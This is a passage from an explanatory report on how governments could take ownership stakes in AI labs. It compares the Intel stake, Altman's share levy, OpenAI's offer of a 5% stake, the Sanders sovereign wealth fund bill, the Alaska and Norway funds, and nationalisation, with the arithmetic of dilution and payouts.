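| Shares in return for support | Taxpayers, and existing owners if the price is low | The agency that made the deal, within its terms | Usually the treasury |
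| Levy in shares | Existing owners, through dilution | A body that the law names | Whoever the law names |
| Nationalisation | Taxpayers if owners get compensation, otherwise the owners | No vote needed: the government appoints the managers | The treasury, or users through lower prices |

Buying shares at the market price makes citizens richer only if the company does better than investors expect. A levy makes them richer immediately, but at the expense of existing owners, including pension savers and, at OpenAI, a charitable foundation.

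### Intel and U.S. Steel

In August 2025 the American government acquired 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, paying about $8.9 billion for 433 million new shares. It paid $20.47 a share when the market price was nearly $25. Most of the money came from grants it had already awarded Intel under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. Taxpayers therefore received shares for money they had expected to give away, and Intel's other shareholders bore the cost because the new shares diluted their stakes.

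By July 2026 Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400%, in a period when chip stocks generally did well, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). The government's stake was then worth roughly $50 billion, or about $150 per American, but none of that has been paid out to the public. Intel stopped paying dividends in 2024. Schena (2026) explains in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* that even if Intel resumed them, the money would go to the government without being earmarked for any particular use. He counts 30 deals like Intel's since January 2025, worth $27 billion in total.

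The government has little say at Intel, where it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. At U.S. Steel it has the opposite arrangement, a "golden share" that carries vetoes but no profit rights. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the government can use it to block plant closures and certain other decisions. In September 2025 U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a mill in Illinois after the administration invoked this power.

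A golden share in an AI lab could let an official stop the release of a model within a day, much faster than ordinary shareholders can act. The official could also use the share to win favours from the lab or to protect jobs before an election.

### Altman's levy of 2.5% a year

In March 2021, long before OpenAI was worth a trillion dollars, Sam Altman proposed a levy in shares (Altman 2021). Every year, companies above a certain size would give an American Equity Fund new shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and landowners would pay the fund, in dollars, 2.5% of the value of their land. Each adult citizen would receive an annual payment from the fund, partly in cash and partly in shares.

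If the new shares make up 2.5% of the enlarged company, every older holding shrinks to 97.5% of its former fraction, including what the public received in previous years. After *n* years, the public's stake is

1 − 0.975^*n*.

After ten years the public's stake comes to 22.4%. This is less than ten times 2.5% (25%) because each new issue also dilutes the shares the public already holds. The figure assumes that the company issues no other shares and that citizens keep all the shares they receive.

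| Assumption | Public's stake after ten years |
|---|---|
| No other new shares, and citizens sell nothing | 22.4% |
| Company also issues 3% a year to staff and investors | 19.7% |
| No other new shares, but citizens sell half of what they receive | 11.2% |

At Anthropic's listing value of $1.5 trillion, the first year's levy would be $37.5 billion, or about $139 per American adult. A 22.4% stake would be worth $336 billion, or about $1,240 each.

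Altman's own estimate was about $13,500 per adult every year, because his levy would cover all large companies and private land. He assumed that American companies, then worth $50 trillion, and land, worth $30 trillion, would double in value over a decade, and that the levy would lower both values by 15%. A 2.5% levy on the resulting $136 trillion would raise $3.4 trillion a year. Companies would contribute about $8,500 of each payment and land about $5,100.

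The 15% looks too low. Suppose a company would pay its shareholders a fraction *y* of its value each year without the levy, and investors expect the levy to last forever. Existing shares then keep only

*y* / (*y* + 0.025)

of their value. With *y* at 3%, they keep 55%, so the price falls by 45%, and the companies' part of the payment drops from $8,500 to about $5,500. Faster growth could make up the difference, and Altman expected AI to provide it.

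He acknowledged that companies might pay money out to shareholders instead of investing it, since a smaller company would owe less. They might also avoid listing, so he suggested letting private companies with over $1 billion of revenue postpone the levy for a limited time and then settle it in shares or cash. He wanted a constitutional amendment to limit the rate, because voters could otherwise keep raising their own payments.

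At GovAI's seminar *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), the tax economist William Gale liked the idea of making everybody an owner but worried that people would move their money into assets the tax didn't cover, such as gold and art. Altman answered that a company is far easier to tax than a person's whole wealth because it has a share price. That is true of a listed lab. Altman also told the audience that his economic and policy predictions were "probably bad".

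The essay does not settle who would vote the shares. If Anthropic paid the levy in Class A shares, the founders' Class F share would still carry 50.1% of the general vote, however long the levy lasted.

### OpenAI's offer of 5%

OpenAI returned to the idea in April 2026 with *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a paper it describes as "early and exploratory". According to The Next Web (2026), the paper suggests a national public wealth fund that AI companies would partly finance. The Decoder reports that the fund would pass proceeds from AI growth directly to citizens. OpenAI left policymakers and the companies to work out together how much the companies would contribute. In August, it awarded grants to 14 outside projects to test and challenge its ideas (OpenAI, *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026).

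OpenAI was meanwhile discussing giving shares to the government. Altman first pitched the idea to the Trump administration in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable, and Trump confirmed the talks in June 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) cites a July *Financial Times* report that the government would pay nothing and hold the shares through a new public fund. Altman wanted other labs to do the same, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would, according to Tom's Hardware. Axios described the talks as very preliminary and expected a deal to need an act of Congress.

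At OpenAI's more recent valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $184 per American. A fund that paid out 4% of its value annually would give each person about $7 a year. If OpenAI issued new shares to create the stake, roughly a quarter of the cost would fall on the OpenAI Foundation, which already holds its shares for the public's benefit.

Some observers doubt the motive for such a small payment. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a political move to please the administration. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the labs want protection from regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. A government that owned part of a struggling lab would have a reason to rescue it. The offer could also be sincere, as Altman has argued for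 shared ownership since 2021, although his original plan would have given the public 5% within about two years and more after that.

The administration ordered plans for an American sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but Schena finds that it has made little progress. Vice President JD Vance indicated in June 2026 that the White House would support extending its stakes in private companies to AI. Anthropic has supported a different approach, which Axios describes as investment accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens.

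### The Sanders bill

The most ambitious plan is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It would give a federal fund half of every large AI company. Schena cites a June survey in which about seven in ten Americans supported a transfer of this size.

The U.S. Senate text covers companies that earn more than $200 million a year from AI models, data centres, AI chips or advanced robotics. Each company would issue new shares until the fund held 50% of every share class. A company such as Alphabet, which also has other businesses, would first have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days.

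Share structures that protect founders would not keep votes from the fund, because the bill covers every class of shares. If SpaceX separated its AI business and kept the same share classes, Musk's share of the votes in that business would fall from 82.4% to 41.2%. The fund would have exactly half the votes at each company, so it could block any shareholder decision but would need at least one other vote to pass one. At Anthropic, it would also receive half of the class that elects most directors, and would presumably have to agree with the Long-Term Benefit Trust on those seats.

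A commission of seven would cast the votes and choose directors for the boards. The president would appoint its members from lists drawn up by the leaders of the House and Senate, with no more than four from one party, and could dismiss them only for cause. Members could not own AI shares or work for an AI company for five years after leaving the commission. The directors chosen by the commission could put workers or public safety ahead of profit without breaking their legal duties, which directors of an ordinary listed company generally can't do.

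The bill bars the commission from voting its shares in competing companies in a way that coordinates their competitive conduct. The clause is meant to stop the fund from creating a cartel, but it might also bar the commission from voting to make every lab pause at once, when its power would matter most. Sanders has said that Americans must be able to slow AI down, so the clause looks like a flaw in the bill.

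The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give every American over $1,000. That 5% would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 each. But under the bill, the payments must not require the fund to sell its shares, and many AI companies pay small dividends or none. If dividends averaged 0.5% of the shares' value, the fund would receive only $35 billion a year, or about $103 per person. The commission could press companies to pay more, but they would then have less to spend on computing.

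The bill would also make it expensive for labs to raise money, because whenever a company issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number. Suppose the company is worth $1,000, half of it privately owned, and it raises $100.

| Owner | Before | After raising $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fund | $500 | $550 |
| Existing private owners | $500 | $450 |
| New investors | None | $100 |

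The existing owners lose $50, so they will agree only if they expect the $100 to create at least $200 of value. Borrowing the money would avoid this penalty, but the lab would then face fixed payments, which could make a pause in releasing models harder to afford.

Critics told The Center Square that the bill would drive AI companies abroad. The bill would still treat a lab as American if it only moved its legal address, but could not stop researchers from starting a new lab in another country. Owners would probably also argue in court that a 50% levy is a seizure of property that requires compensation.

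In *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, Mollenkamp (2026) considered Sanders's bill unlikely to become law under the Republican majority. Like the tax bills, it will have to be reintroduced in the next Congress, and Trump could still veto it.

### How Alaska and Norway share oil money

Alaska's Permanent Fund, which dates from 1976, is the usual model for paying citizens directly. It holds about $91 billion, mostly from oil. According to the Senate bill, each resident received $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. Schena reports a payment of $1,200 for 2026.

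These payments depend on politics as well as on investment returns. The state now draws nearly $4 billion a year from the fund, but only about a fifth of that goes to residents as payments, and the rest pays for public services. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for that year's payment, and in 2017 Alaska's Supreme Court ruled that residents had no automatic right to it. Politicians could also cut payments from an AI fund that needed Congress to approve each one, as Sanders's would.

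Alaska also has fewer than 800,000 people. A national fund that spent 4% of its value each year would need about $10 trillion to pay 340 million Americans $1,200 each annually.

Norway's fund is far larger, at $2.1 trillion according to The Fulcrum, or about $375,000 for each Norwegian. The government may spend roughly the fund's expected long-run return, about 3% a year, through the ordinary budget, but the fund makes no payments to individuals.

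Norway limits the fund's power over companies. The fund invests only abroad and may not own more than 10% of the voting shares of a listed company. The central bank manages the fund and casts its votes under rules from the finance ministry. It publishes most voting decisions five days before a company's meeting. The fund has voted against Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, but other shareholders cast enough votes to approve it.

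Even so, financial interests have influenced Norway's rules. A council on ethics used to recommend which companies the fund should exclude. In November 2025, parliament suspended this system while it wrote new guidelines, after the government warned that the old ones might force the fund to sell large American technology companies. A government that regulated the companies it owned would face a more direct conflict than Norway, which does not regulate those companies' AI models.

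Both funds invested oil income broadly, so a fall in one industry does limited damage. Sanders's fund would hold only AI companies. If their shares fell by three quarters, as Meta's did in 2021 and 2022, a $1,030 payment would fall to about $257. Futurism similarly objects that OpenAI's plan would tie people's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts. On the other hand, AI shares would be useful insurance against losing work to AI. Selling some of them would make the fund safer but reduce its voting power.

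### The case for nationalising the labs

Security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders propose full state ownership of OpenAI and Anthropic if the two companies fail on the stock market (*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, August 2026). They argue that the labs might never earn lasting profits, because new models lose their value within months and competitors give away similar ones. But many people would miss the products if the companies collapsed.

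One proposal would split each lab in two. A national laboratory under Congress's supervision would develop the models, and local or regional utilities would run the computers, with rules on what they could charge. Without shareholders to satisfy, the labs could publish their work, use only licensed data and stop duplicating one another's training runs. Staff would receive civil service pay, and executives and investors would get no generous payout.

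The case depends on a condition that has not been met. Anthropic listed three months later at $1.5 trillion. Buying it and OpenAI at their latest valuations would cost $2.75 trillion, more than half of a year's federal revenue. If the labs did fail, the government could buy them cheaply, but it would then be buying them when they had the least power. A lab with a decisive lead would be extremely expensive.

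A rescue can also be expensive. The Treasury put about $50 billion into General Motors during the financial crisis, took a 61% stake, and had lost more than $10 billion by the time it sold its last shares in 2013. Anthropic now spends around $70 billion a year, about a third of the $200 billion that Schneier and Sanders say the federal government spends on all research and development. Revenue from customers would cover much of Anthropic's spending only if the best researchers accepted civil service pay.

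A public lab could operate alongside the private ones. Schneier and Sanders note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski calls for a "research commons", where public and charitable money would give independent scientists access to frontier models and large amounts of computing power. He accepts that it could not match the biggest labs' budgets. It could still check their safety claims, and it would add a source of expertise that neither founders nor investors control.

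### When the regulator owns the company

Axios points out that if the government owned part of OpenAI, it would have a financial interest in decisions about limiting the release of OpenAI's models. The size of this conflict of interest depends on the stake. If delaying a model cut OpenAI's value by 4%, a 5% stake would lose $2.5 billion in value, which is tiny next to federal revenue. If AI shares in general fell by 10%, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, or about $2,000 per American.

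The corporate tax already gives the government up to 21% of a profitable lab's profits, so a 5% stake would add to an existing conflict of interest. But a fund that pays citizens directly makes the money lost by restricting a lab much easier to see. Voters who expect $1,000 a year from AI companies may punish a politician who halts a model.

Evidence from other industries supports the concern. David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private facilities under American clean air and drinking water laws in *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016). The public ones broke the rules more often and were less likely to be penalized. Shareholders bear the fines on a private company, but taxpayers or customers bear those on a public utility, whose managers may also have political allies.

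A government can reduce the problem by separating ownership from regulation. Norway has done this in its oil industry since 1972, with a state oil company, a technical regulator and a ministry that sets policy. The current American administration's approach is less reassuring, because the agencies that make deals often regulate the same industries. The Commerce Department, for example, negotiated the Intel stake and also controls exports of advanced chips.

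### Other countries and state power

An American fund would pay Americans, but people in other countries may also lose work to the labs' models. State control could also cut foreigners off from the models. Fortune (2026) reports that the June 2026 order that made Anthropic suspend its Fable and Mythos models was an export control meant to ban foreign access. OpenAI, also under government pressure, at first limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners. The government owned no share in either company, so private ownership does not guarantee access for other countries.

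Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes sharing control among several governments. The United States and its allies would train the most advanced models together with companies, and countries would join partly to get access to advanced chips. He argues that this would be safer and more legitimate than a project run by one company or country. Allies could object if the United States wanted to misuse the system. But the plan would eventually absorb the remaining projects, leaving fewer independent developers, and China would at first be outside it.

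The most serious objection to nationalisation is that it would combine the power of AI with powers that only the state has, such as policing, taxation and war. As a private company, Anthropic could refuse to allow mass surveillance and fight the Pentagon's retaliation in court. If it had been a government agency, the president could have replaced its head with someone willing to allow the surveillance, and there would have been no company to bring a lawsuit. Individual officials could still refuse, resign or leak, but they would have much less protection than a company with its own money and lawyers. Bostrom prefers open investment to a national project partly for this reason.

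Supporters of nationalisation can reply that a government, unlike a founder, answers to voters. This argument is strong where elections are fair, courts are independent and Congress knows what the lab is doing. It is weakest for secret military work, and a government that controlled very capable AI might use it to weaken those institutions.

### State stakes and stock market listings compared

One way to compare how widely different arrangements spread income is to ask how much of each $100 of gains would reach the poorer half of American households. They own about 1% of household stock. If a state fund holds a fraction *s* of a company and divides its gains equally, and American households own the rest in the usual proportions, the poorer half receives

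$100 × (0.5*s* + 0.01(1 − *s*)).

The table compares control by the number of groups that could stop a lab from releasing a dangerous model. Two bodies count as one if the same people choose both. The table omits courts and Congress because they might intervene under any arrangement.

| Arrangement | Poorer half's part of $100 | Groups that can say no |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX as listed | $1 | 2: Musk and the federal administration |
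| Anthropic as listed | $1 | 3: founders, trust and administration |
| Anthropic with a 5% state stake and no votes | $3.45 | 3: the same |
| Anthropic after ten years of Altman's levy, without votes | $12 | 3: the same |
| Anthropic under the Sanders bill | $25.50 | Up to 4: the commission as well |
| Anthropic as a government agency | $50 | 1: the administration |

The income figures are upper limits for the state stakes, because they assume that the fund pays everything out in equal shares. If a government copied Alaska and paid residents a fifth of the money, the result would depend on who benefited from the public services funded by the rest.

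The commission counts as a fourth group only if it is independent of the president. Since 2020 the Supreme Court has weakened laws that stop presidents from dismissing the heads of agencies. If the president could dismiss the commissioners, the Sanders bill would add no independent check and would give the administration half the votes at every large AI company.

Listing a lab does not give the public power over it, because public shareholders' votes cannot stop a controller. A state stake without votes does not give the public power either, but it spreads the income much more widely than selling shares to people with savings. Shares like Anthropic's Class N would suit a public fund meant only to share the money. Congress could then give the power to stop a model release to a regulator that holds no shares and does not depend on the labs for its budget.
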